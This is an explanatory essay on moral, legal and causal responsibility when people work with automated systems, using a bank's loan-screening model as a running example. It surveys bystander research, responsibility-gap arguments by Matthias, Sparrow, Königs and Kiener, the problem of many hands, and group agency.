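# Responsibility in Human-Automation Teams: Psychological and Philosophical Foundations

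## What responsibility means and how people share work with machines

A human-automation team is one or more people and an automated system whose joint work produces an outcome. Examples are a pilot and an autopilot, or a radiologist and the software that flags suspicious scans. When the joint work does harm, it is easy to confuse who is responsible with who feels responsible and whom other people blame. These can differ. An operator, meaning the person who works with, supervises or can override the automated system, may feel little responsibility for a harm she could easily have stopped, or be publicly blamed for one she had no real chance of preventing.

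Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to screen loan applications. The model recommends which applications to refuse, and a loan officer confirms each refusal before the bank sends it. Months later, the bank discovers that the model has been marking down people with short credit histories, and that the officer has confirmed refusals for many applicants who qualified. Whether she is responsible depends on which sense of "responsible" one means.

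### The senses of responsibility

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain, reprinted in Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, to show that the word "responsibility" has many senses. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, courts found him criminally and civilly responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Hart sorted these uses into four senses: role, cause, liability and capacity (the ability to understand and control one's own behaviour). *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to automated systems, taking capacity for granted in human adults and treating moral responsibility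 as a separate sense.

Causal responsibility is how much a party's action contributed to an outcome, whether or not the party deserves blame. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory to decide whether a party was a cause at all. The party's contribution must be a necessary element of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The model's recommendation, the bank's rule that confirmed refusals take effect, and the officer's confirmation are together enough to produce a refusal, but the first two are not enough without the confirmation. So the officer is a cause, as are the engineers who trained the model and the manager who bought it, and the test does not rank them.

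Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position. If the officer's job description tells her to check every recommendation against the applicant's file, she failed in a duty each time she confirmed a refusal that the file plainly contradicted. Porter and colleagues add that an organisation can fairly impose a duty only if it defines the duty clearly, fits it to the context, makes it feasible and keeps it from conflicting with the person's other duties. A quota that leaves one minute per file would undermine the officer's duty to check. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that role responsibilities can also go wrong when nobody assigns them, when two people receive the same one, or when nobody communicates them. At the bank, the data team might assume that the officer catches the model's errors, while the officer assumes that the data team has already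 caught them.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it, and in this case it may not fall on the officer. Under the common law, an employer can be vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. If the refusals amount to a legal wrong, the bank is the natural defendant.

Responsibility can also mean answerability, which is being someone whom others can properly ask for reasons. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, explains this with the example of a damaged car. The owner comes home, and a driver admits to having hit it. The owner should not blame the driver yet, but can demand an explanation. The driver may have swerved to miss a child, which would justify what he did, or the steering on his well-maintained car may have failed, which would excuse him. In both cases he accepts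 that the damage is his to explain. A driver who had been knocked unconscious by an unforeseeable fit could deny that the damage was his to explain.

The loan officer is answerable for the refusals because she confirmed them, but she may be unable to justify them. "The model recommended it" explains why she clicked but gives the applicant no reason for the refusal. The applicant can't simply turn to the model instead. Trystan Goetze points out in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, that an applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons, dispute them and go to the adviser's supervisor, whereas a computer system responds only to the inputs its designers built it to accept.

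### Control and knowledge

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an action or outcome. Philosophers usually set two requirements for it, a control condition and a knowledge condition, and Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces both back at least to Aristotle. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* illustrates them with a visitor who breaks a vase. He is not to blame if a running child knocked him into it, because he lacked control, or if he opened a door onto it just after someone had put it there, because he lacked knowledge.

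Philosophers have long disagreed about what control is. On one traditional view, it depends on whether the person could have done otherwise. By that standard the officer had control over every refusal, since she could always have declined to confirm. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that control depends on whether the psychological process behind the action was responsive to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes their 1998 account as the most influential of its type. An officer who reads each file, and who would have rejected the recommendation had the file given her grounds, clearly has control in this sense. It is much harder to say whether an officer who has slipped into clicking "confirm" whatever the file contains has it too, though she may still be to blame for letting the habit form.

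The knowledge condition is just as contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. On the usual view, John is blameworthy only if he is aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives open to him, though many philosophers require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if he had thrown away the operating booklet without reading it, most philosophers would hold that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him.

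The officer knew that she was refusing loans and that she could choose not to, but she did not know that the applicants qualified. Her ignorance looks culpable when the file showed that they qualified and she never opened it, but not when the model had used data that nobody showed her. She can therefore be morally responsible for some of the refusals and not for others, although she pressed the same button each time.

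Michael Zimmerman and several other philosophers would excuse her more often. They argue that ignorance is culpable only if it results from something the person did knowing it was wrong, such as skipping a briefing on the model's weaknesses that she knew she ought to attend. A careless officer who never thought about the matter would usually escape blame. Their critics reply that people could then avoid blame simply by not thinking about what they do. The dispute matters for automation because an operator who lets a machine's error through is more likely to have overlooked something than to have intended harm.

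The engineers and managers may have excuses too. If nobody meets both conditions and blame still seems appropriate, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

### Looking back and looking ahead

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes retrospective responsibility, or blame for what someone has already done, from prospective responsibility, or a duty to do something or see to it. The two can fall on different people, or on the same person at different times. An officer who was blameless for the wrongful refusals may still have a duty to reopen the files once the error comes to light. Goetze compares the makers and users of an automated system to parents. Parents do not control everything a child does and cannot foresee it all, yet others expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. On his account, the developers and the bank's staff owe the applicants the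 same, even if none of them meets the usual conditions for blame.

A second distinction, between being responsible and being held responsible, affects how to read any survey of whom people blame. Oimann and Tollon draw this distinction in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* and ask which of the two determines the other. Many philosophers hold that being responsible comes first and depends on facts about a person's control and knowledge, so public anger at the loan officer is at best evidence of whether she deserves it. Others follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that responsibility consists in resentment, gratitude and similar reactions. They give the anger much more weight, though they usually add that it must be appropriate to its target.

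### How people and machines divide the work

Automation seldom takes over a whole job at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the bank, software pulls the credit record, the model estimates the chance of repayment and recommends a refusal, and another program sends the letter once the officer confirms. She keeps only part of the third function, choosing an action. Much of what she would need to choose well comes from the first two, which she no longer performs. An officer who once interviewed applicants and weighed their answers now judges a recommendation based on the model's estimate.

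Systems also differ in how much a person takes part while they run. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, describes a human "in the loop" as one whose input the system needs at every stage, like a pilot who authorises each step after an AI system has identified a target. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in, but does not direct it from moment to moment. When humans are "out of the loop", nobody intervenes while the system runs. The Spanish government's open-data site, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of a system that regulates a building's air conditioning from sensor readings, with no person validating each decision.

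The same bank could run its loan model in any of these ways, and the officer's responsibility would differ in each. If she approves every refusal, her approval brings each one about. If refusals go out automatically while she watches a screen with a stop button, her part in a wrongful refusal is an omission, and her blame depends on whether she could have noticed in time. If the system runs without her, she contributes nothing to the individual refusals, and whoever decided to run it that way answers for them.

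There are also finer scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. For AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, ARC adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). At the first level, the user directs every action. At the fourth, the agent asks for approval only when it fails or reaches a risky step, and at the fifth, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. For the fourth level, Feng and colleagues list the open problem of how to keep users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. A formal role as approver does not guarantee that a person meets the control condition or has a sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an event through one's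 own action.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists knew long before AI agents existed that people may be less likely to act when others could act too. In that situation, each person feels less of a duty to act, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. The classic experiment on it is in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Their work was prompted by a newspaper account, since disputed, of 38 witnesses who did nothing while a woman was murdered in New York.

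Their subjects were 72 students at New York University. Each sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion of personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and call for help. Only one microphone was live at a time, so the subject could neither talk to the other listeners nor find out what they were doing. The experimenters varied how many others she believed were listening and timed how long she took to leave her room, stopping after six minutes. The main comparison covered 52 of the students:

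| Other listeners the subject believed in | Subjects | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one of such a group reports before the fit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is calculated with Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that one person reports and *n* is the number of people listening. By the end of the fit, five listeners were no more likely than one to get the victim help, because each was much less likely to report it. Five listeners did worse early on, with no chance of having helped after 45 seconds, compared with about 50% for a lone listener. Few subjects were tested in each condition, so it is partly luck that the three figures are so close, but the fall in individual reporting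 from 85% to 31% is large. Every subject who believed she was alone eventually reported the fit, compared with 62% of those in the largest groups.

Darley and Latané had predicted this for three reasons. Several onlookers share the duty to help and any blame for not helping, and each can suppose that somebody else is already doing something. Many of the students who never left their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so indifference does not explain the result. Subjects who believed others were listening also said this had made no difference to what they did, which is a reason to distrust an operator's own report of how a partner affects her.

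Like those students, a loan officer working with a model can tell herself that another party is handling the task. In other respects her situation is worse. The seizure was unmistakable, but a wrongful refusal looks the same on the screen as a correct one, so she has to look for errors before she can ask whether they are hers to deal with. The students had to guess what the other listeners were doing, while she sees the model's answer before she has formed a view, and it points her towards one decision. The formula also assumes that each observer acts independently, but she works from data that the model has already sorted.

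The partner's competence may also matter more when the partner is a machine. In one variation, five women believed that the other listener was a premedical student with emergency-ward experience, and all five still reported the fit. But five people are too few to support a conclusion, and fetching the experimenter took no medical skill, whereas checking a credit model takes some of the skill for which the bank bought the model.

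The largest difference between sharing work with people and sharing it with a machine is where the responsibility goes. When five people hear a seizure and none of them helps, the victim can still question and blame each of them afterwards. Porter and colleagues take what they describe as the standard view, that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. The model can take over some of the officer's checking but not her duty to check. If she stops feeling that duty, nobody else holds it unless the bank has assigned it to another person.

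*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) examined how people assign responsibility for bail decisions made with AI advice. People ascribed tasks and obligations to humans more than to AI systems, but ascribed causal responsibility, blame and liability to both to a similar degree. Some of the blame for a bad decision may therefore go to an AI system, which had no duty to breach and cannot pay compensation.

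## Whether automation leaves harms for which nobody is responsible

The loan officer has an excuse for the wrongful refusals based on data nobody showed her. Suppose also that the engineers tested the model well, and it began to mark down applicants with short credit histories only later, as it kept learning from new borrowers' repayments. Applicants still lost loans they should have had, but it is hard to name anyone who deserves blame. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since 2004.

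### Matthias on machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what a device will do in normal use. An operator who follows the manual takes over control from the manufacturer and becomes responsible for the results. If the device has a flaw and does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias applies this even to candles. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is himself to blame, but he can blame the maker if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

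Learning machines upset this arrangement, according to Matthias. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour depends partly on what it encounters there, so its makers can neither predict nor control what it does in a given case.
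3. Often the operator cannot control it either.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

He adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease. He therefore expects the gap to widen.

Most of the paper argues that makers lose control. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can find and correct a faulty line. An expert system, which draws conclusions from written rules, is harder to follow as it runs, but engineers can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, so engineers can only try inputs and observe the outputs. A machine that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes in order to learn.

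Matthias gives the example of a ninety-floor tower whose lifts learn the building's traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they should learn to wait there, and afterwards they should learn to stop waiting there. If they leave an executive stranded for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. In Matthias's view, statistics do not help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not rule out a particular failure.

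The operator can lack control for several reasons. Software that runs sixteen lifts, or a nuclear power plant, reacts too fast and tracks too many variables for a person to oversee it. Sometimes the machine has information that the operator doesn't. Matthias also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers set it to err towards false alarms, which can do healthy patients serious financial and emotional harm. A pathologist could take responsibility for the diagnoses by verifying each one, but a clinic with a pathologist would not need the program.

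The bank has its expert on hand. She could have exercised the control that Matthias thinks is missing over the refusals that the file contradicted, so his argument does not apply to them. It does apply to the refusals that rested on hidden data, but even there it would be weaker if the engineers had frozen the model before release, because they could then have tested the exact version that the bank used, though not on every possible applicant.

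### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. He supposes that nothing malfunctioned and that the system knew the situation and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the system does it.

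The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly for Sparrow, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

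Armed forces prefer to hold the commander who ordered the mission responsible. The commander can be compared to an artillery officer, who accepts the risk that shells will land off target and is responsible when they do. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails for weapons that choose their own targets. Their makers advertise them as more accurate than ordinary weapons, so their autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. If the machine really chooses the target, the commander would be taking the blame for a decision he did not control.

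Sparrow holds that for a machine to be morally responsible means that it can fittingly be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. The machine's suffering would have to be real enough that people would owe it compensation if they punished it and then found it innocent. No existing or planned weapon came close to being able to suffer in this way. If one ever could, sending it to war would be as grave as sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

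Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. He concludes that using the weapons would be wrong, because just conduct in war requires that someone be responsible for each death, which he considers the least respect an army owes its enemies. Matthias, by contrast, accepts that autonomous machines will be used and wants morality and law to adapt to them.

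Sparrow's argument depends on more than unpredictability, since he grants that a child assassin might be a more reliable killer than a bomb. The child's act is beyond the officer's control because the child makes its own choices, and a weapon would be comparable only if it had something like ends of its own. The loan model has no such ends. Sparrow himself holds that when a thing with little or no autonomy contributes to a harm, any responsibility falls on the person who put it in place, which here means the bank.

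Sparrow does raise a version of the problem that fits the loan officer. A fighter pilot may make the final decision on whether to fire, yet depend on a display in which software has already labelled each aircraft friend or foe. Sparrow doubts that the pilot is straightforwardly responsible for the result if the label is wrong.

### What counts as a gap

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow us to assign and how much robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because nobody could reasonably be expected to be morally responsible for it. But there can be a gap even when some people are partly responsible. For example, nearly 200 people drowned when a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts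 could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, uses a narrower definition, under which a gap exists only if nobody at all is responsible for what an autonomous system did and the system's autonomy is the reason. Suppose the bank's data team had been slightly careless about monitoring the model, and hundreds of people lost loans as a result. Da Silva's definition could count this as a gap, since slight carelessness seems too small a fault to match the harm, but Königs's could not. Some disputes about whether gaps exist are therefore partly disputes about what the word means. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be split in two.

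Writers also disagree about what is missing. In 2016 John Danaher described a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody and nobody deserves it. This is partly a claim about psychology, since people can want to punish someone whether or not they are right to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish four gaps, which the loan case can illustrate:

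| Gap | What is missing | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The engineers, managers and officer all took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to reflect on their own conduct and explain that of others | The officer cannot explain to a colleague why they refused an applicant |
| Public accountability | Reasons that the public can obtain for a decision | A regulator asks for the grounds of a refusal and the bank has none to give |
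| Active responsibility | People's understanding of how their actions relate to the technology's | The data team does not realise that its choice of repayment records shapes later refusals |

Closing one gap may leave another open. Software that explained each refusal would help the regulator but would not make anyone culpable. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap and thinks the urgent problem is that people who work with AI do not see its results as their own. Da Silva objects that grouping such different problems together invites confusion, and he seems right, at least about Matthias's argument. If that argument is sound, it shows that sometimes nobody is culpable, but a bank with an obviously culpable manager could still be unable to give a regulator its reasons for a refusal.

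### Blaming the decision to deploy

One reply rejects Matthias's premise that responsibility requires control over what the machine does. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, compares the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car then, but she knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive. Likewise, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon cannot tell whether it will kill civilians, but knows that it might. The chapter also reaches the opposite conclusion to Sparrow's about child soldiers. It argues that if a child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer who enlisted the child responsible.

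Khomkhunsorn likewise argues that partial or indirect control is enough for blame. Gong (2025) proposes that when no one seems responsible, responsibility should fall mainly on people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. Gong holds that every supposed gap contains at least one such person. The bank's managers meet both conditions, but the staff of a charity that installed the cancer program in a rural clinic might not expect to benefit personally.

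Whether this reply succeeds depends on why the driver is at fault. Suppose she had gone many years without a seizure, and her doctor had told her that she was now as safe as anyone else on the road. She would still know that a seizure was possible, yet few people would blame her for driving. She is blameworthy in the original case because the risk was unreasonable. If the bank's model made fewer errors than the officers whose judgement it replaced, and the bank monitored it properly, the bank did no wrong by installing it, and nobody can trace the refusals to an earlier fault. Matthias anticipated part of this. He wrote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings, but that this differs from being responsible for a particular failure, and that there may have been no safer system to sell.

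Responsibility also depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm. According to the handbook chapter, users need only foresee the kind of accident that could happen, and there may be a gap when they could not foresee even that. The bank foresaw that some refusals would be wrongful, but so does every lender, including one that uses only careful human officers, and it would be strange to think them all blameworthy. But if blame required foreseeing the exact pattern of error, almost nobody who used a learning machine would ever be to blame. The reply works best between these extremes, where the bank knew that models like this one drift and could easily have checked for it.

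Königs uses the same point to ask those who believe in responsibility gaps to be more specific. An engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify its risks is clearly to blame if it injures bystanders, no matter how unpredictable the vehicle is. So a gap can arise only if everyone took reasonable care and meant no harm. Königs asks what careful conduct would be blameworthy with a conventional machine but is excused when the machine is autonomous, and he finds no clear answer in the literature.

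The case of the careful bank suggests comparing the machine with a person rather than with another machine. If a human officer had slowly come to distrust short credit histories and had refused these applicants without looking further, she would probably have been to blame. The model did much the same, but nobody is to blame for it. Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which Da Silva discusses, includes this comparison. A gap exists when nobody is responsible for what the system did, but a person who had done the same thing would have been. Königs objects that this leaves it unclear which person to imagine, since some people would have had an excuse. The objection is much weaker if the comparison is with an officer who has the ordinary duties of the job and no special excuse.

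Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, would still deny that there is a gap. On their view, a harm is either blameless or one for which designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine are indirectly to blame. They could accept every step of Matthias's argument for the careful bank and say that nothing is missing, just as nothing is missing when an attentive driver hits a pedestrian who runs into the road. The disagreement then depends on whether the applicants are right to want someone to blame. If they simply had bad luck, there is no more of a gap than after a storm. But they can reply that it was not chance, because the bank judged them, and did so unfairly in a way that would have been somebody's fault had a person made the judgement.

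Part of a responsibility gap may remain even when someone was careless. Königs notes that Danaher does not think negligence alone justifies retribution. On that view, an angry public could learn exactly who failed to monitor the model and still have nobody it could justly punish.

### Old, harmless and welcome gaps

Other critics say the problem is not new. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because his signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss. The ferry disaster shows that ordinary organisations can produce a gap too, at least on Da Silva's definition. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed gap in AI reduces to older problems about harms with many contributors and about the responsibility of groups. According to Oimann and Tollon, the trouble comes from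 how people think about responsibility, not from advanced technology.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the bronze giant Talos and the Golem as early models of artificial agents that act on delegated authority. It places moral responsibility entirely with human actors and institutions, though it acknowledges that opacity and limited control complicate the matter. This may be a sound way to assign duties, but it does not show that any particular engineer or manager had the control and knowledge that blame requires.

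Although the problem is old, automation may make it more widespread. Matthias worries that cases like the Mars vehicle, once exceptional, are becoming routine. Sparrow makes a similar point about war. He thinks there will always be some deaths for which nobody is responsible, and regards these as regrettable failures, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes such deaths typical. The bank's model also affects every application the bank receives, whereas one officer with a bad habit affects only some of them.

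Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would do little harm even if they existed. He considers the two fears he takes to be most serious, that gaps would encourage harmful behaviour and that they would violate the rules of just conduct in war, and finds neither convincing. The handbook chapter reaches a similar view by examining the purposes of blame. One purpose is to prevent the harm from happening again, but a programmer can often do that by correcting the system. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which people can also do in other ways, such as by holding a funeral.

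Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is a weak answer to Königs, who defines a gap as the absence of a responsible person, whether or not anyone minds. Da Silva gives a better reason for concern, which is that gaps can leave victims without an explanation, an apology or compensation. The bank could supply some of these without finding a culprit. It could retrain the model, reopen the files and pay for losses, and a court could make it pay whether or not anyone was at fault. If it did all this promptly, the remaining gap would matter much less. But a programmer corrects a system only if someone has noticed the error and made it her job to fix it, and the prospect of blame is one reason organisations look for errors.

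In a 2022 paper, Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are desirable. He has in mind tragic choices, in which even the right decision causes harm that seems to call for a response. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will each die without it. Da Silva sets out the three ways of coping that Danaher compares. People can deny that the choice is tragic, accept that it is and bear the burden of having made it, or delegate it to someone or something else. Danaher thinks each is appropriate in some cases. Delegating to a machine spares people anguish that the machine does not feel, and it can help to get the right thing done when people would shrink from it. In such cases he would leave the gap open rather than look for someone to hold responsible.

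His argument does not help the bank, since refusing a qualified applicant is a mistake, not a tragic choice. It may also be weaker than it seems in the hospital case. Someone has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one more likely to survive, and that person has made the tragic choice in advance for many patients. Delegation would spare the doctor on duty from making the choice, which may be reason enough to delegate, but the patient's family could still ask who set the rule and why.

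### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), disagrees with Matthias and Sparrow and thinks automation leaves many people responsible for a harm, not nobody. By responsibility he means answerability. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

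Kiener supports this with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, and they are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care. Kiener explains this with John Gardner's idea that a reason persists when someone fails to act on it. If a father had good reason to take his children to the beach today and did not, he now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's duty to guard against accidents persists afterwards as a duty to do the next best thing, which includes answering for the accident.

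By this test, many people are answerable for harms involving AI. The bank's engineers, testers and managers all contributed to the refusals and had duties to guard against errors. So did the officer, however carefully she read the files. Kiener denies that answerability shrinks as more people share it. A small contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer, but does not remove it. Only people who contributed nothing are not answerable, such as a developer whose faulty backup system would have crashed a car if another fault had not crashed it first. The difficulty on this view is practical, because the victims cannot hold everyone answerable and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

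Kiener admits that his case for answerability without fault is not conclusive. David Shoemaker, one of the theorists he discusses, holds that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Even if Kiener is right, he has rejected the control premise only for answerability. That counts against Matthias, whose idea of responsibility includes having to explain oneself and who thinks that this too requires control. But it does not affect Matthias's conclusion that nobody deserves blame.

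Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harms, nobody needs to be to blame unless their answers reveal a fault. He challenges those who believe in gaps to say what else blame would add. The bank's applicants might accept that and still be dissatisfied. On Kiener's account, a person can discharge her duty by saying truthfully that she took care and that the failure was beyond her control. An applicant could hear this from twenty people and still not learn why the bank refused her, which would matter to her even if the culpability gap no longer did.

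### Taking responsibility by declaration

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow that even if nobody is otherwise responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does. They accept most of Sparrow's argument but deny that blaming the commander must be unfair, since he agreed to bear the blame.

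Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, rejects the version in which the commander takes on liability to blame and punishment. He argues that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, before or after it happens, by saying that they are, much as they can give permission by consenting. The bank's chief executive could announce that she will answer for the model's refusals, and applicants would then have someone to question.

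The obvious objection is that saying "I am responsible" does not make it true, and for blame this objection looks decisive. If the chief executive did nothing wrong, saying she is responsible cannot make her deserve punishment. If she did do something wrong, she was to blame before she spoke, and there was no gap to fill. Da Silva reports a similar dilemma from Kiener's own work, and adds that David Enoch, who also defends taking responsibility, does not think people can choose to accept blame.

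Answerability is easier to take on, because it consists largely of duties, and people create duties for themselves whenever they make a promise. In a further defence, Kiener (2024) argues that if many people were answerable all along, the chief executive need not create her answerability. By stepping forward, she permits the applicants to direct their questions to her, so they no longer single her out arbitrarily.

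This works only if the declaration is voluntary. A bank that wrote it into every loan officer's contract would make its least powerful employees answer for a model they could neither inspect nor change. The chief executive is a better candidate because she can order the engineers to investigate and can reopen the files.

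## Whether a person and a machine can be responsible together

A chief executive who answers for the loan model speaks for a whole bank, where many people contributed to the refusals. Blame might belong to several of them jointly, or to the bank itself. Some philosophers would also assign some of the blame to the model.

### The problem of many hands

Now suppose the bank's staff were less careful. An engineer skipped a test on applicants with short credit histories, a manager set a quota of one minute per file, and the officer stopped opening the files. Each did something slightly wrong, and hundreds of qualified applicants were denied loans. No single fault seems to deserve blame in proportion to the harm. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy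 that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

Thompson rejects the two usual responses, hierarchical and collective responsibility. He would ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Many excuses fail this test. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) discusses the excuse that if the official hadn't done it, someone else would have. This is true of the loan officer, since the bank would have put another person at the screen. But if it excused her, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Executives also can't excuse themselves by saying they did not foresee the particular mistake if staff had strong incentives to hurry and such mistakes were likely.

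Thompson thinks investigators could find many more responsible individuals than they usually do, but he concedes that the harm may still exceed what those individuals together could reasonably be blamed for. This is a problem only if blame should match the harm. Someone who thinks blame should match the fault can say that three small faults deserve three small amounts of blame, however many applicants suffered. People who find this unsatisfying often assign the remaining blame to the organisation.

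### When a group is an agent

A bank can be to blame only if it is an agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on his earlier work with Philip Pettit to explain when a group is one. An agent has representations of the world and goals, and can act on both. Companies, courts and governments can qualify. List argues that social scientists cannot explain what such groups do without ascribing goals to them, which he takes as a provisional reason to think the goals are real. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

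One might object that a bank's judgements are only those of its staff. List's answer draws on formal results about how groups combine opinions. Imagine a credit committee whose rules allow it to refuse a loan only if three grounds all hold, and which settles each ground by majority vote:

| | Is income unstable? | Are debts too high? | Is the credit history too short? | Refuse the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
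| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The committee refuses the loan even though every member would grant it. The result would be the same if the third vote came from a model.

The example shows that a group's judgement can differ from that of all its members, but it does not show that the members are blameless. They could have noticed the odd result, and someone chose the voting rule. On List's account, members can be responsible for a group's action if they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. He denies only that their responsibility must add up to what one person would bear for the same act.

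A group needs more than agency to be blameworthy, since animals are agents too. List adds that the group must be able to judge its choices morally and respond to those judgements, have the information it needs to do so, and control what it does. A company with a working ethics committee may qualify, because outsiders can raise a moral objection and get a reasoned reply or a change of policy. If the ferry company in the 1987 disaster met these conditions, a court could have held the company itself responsible for its sloppy procedures.

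### Groups with machines among their members

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, asks whether a group can still be held responsible when some of its members are AI agents. His example of collective wrongdoing is Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk, and the state covered it up. Many of the individuals involved may deserve only a little blame, but he thinks the state deserves a great deal.

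Storrs-Fox thinks that only an agent with some moral understanding can be culpable, which is why few people consider a dog guilty of dirtying a carpet. A human organisation gets that understanding from its members and keeps it when machines join. But it is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply that understanding to the act, and this requires people in the right roles. If the bank handed all its lending to AI agents and kept human staff only to run its buildings and canteen, those people would know that unfair refusals are wrong, but nothing in their jobs would let them apply that knowledge to a loan.

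An officer who confirms each refusal seems better placed to contribute moral judgement, but if she has only one minute per file, she may contribute little more than the canteen staff. Storrs-Fox's essay does not settle her case because it leaves open exactly which roles people must fill.

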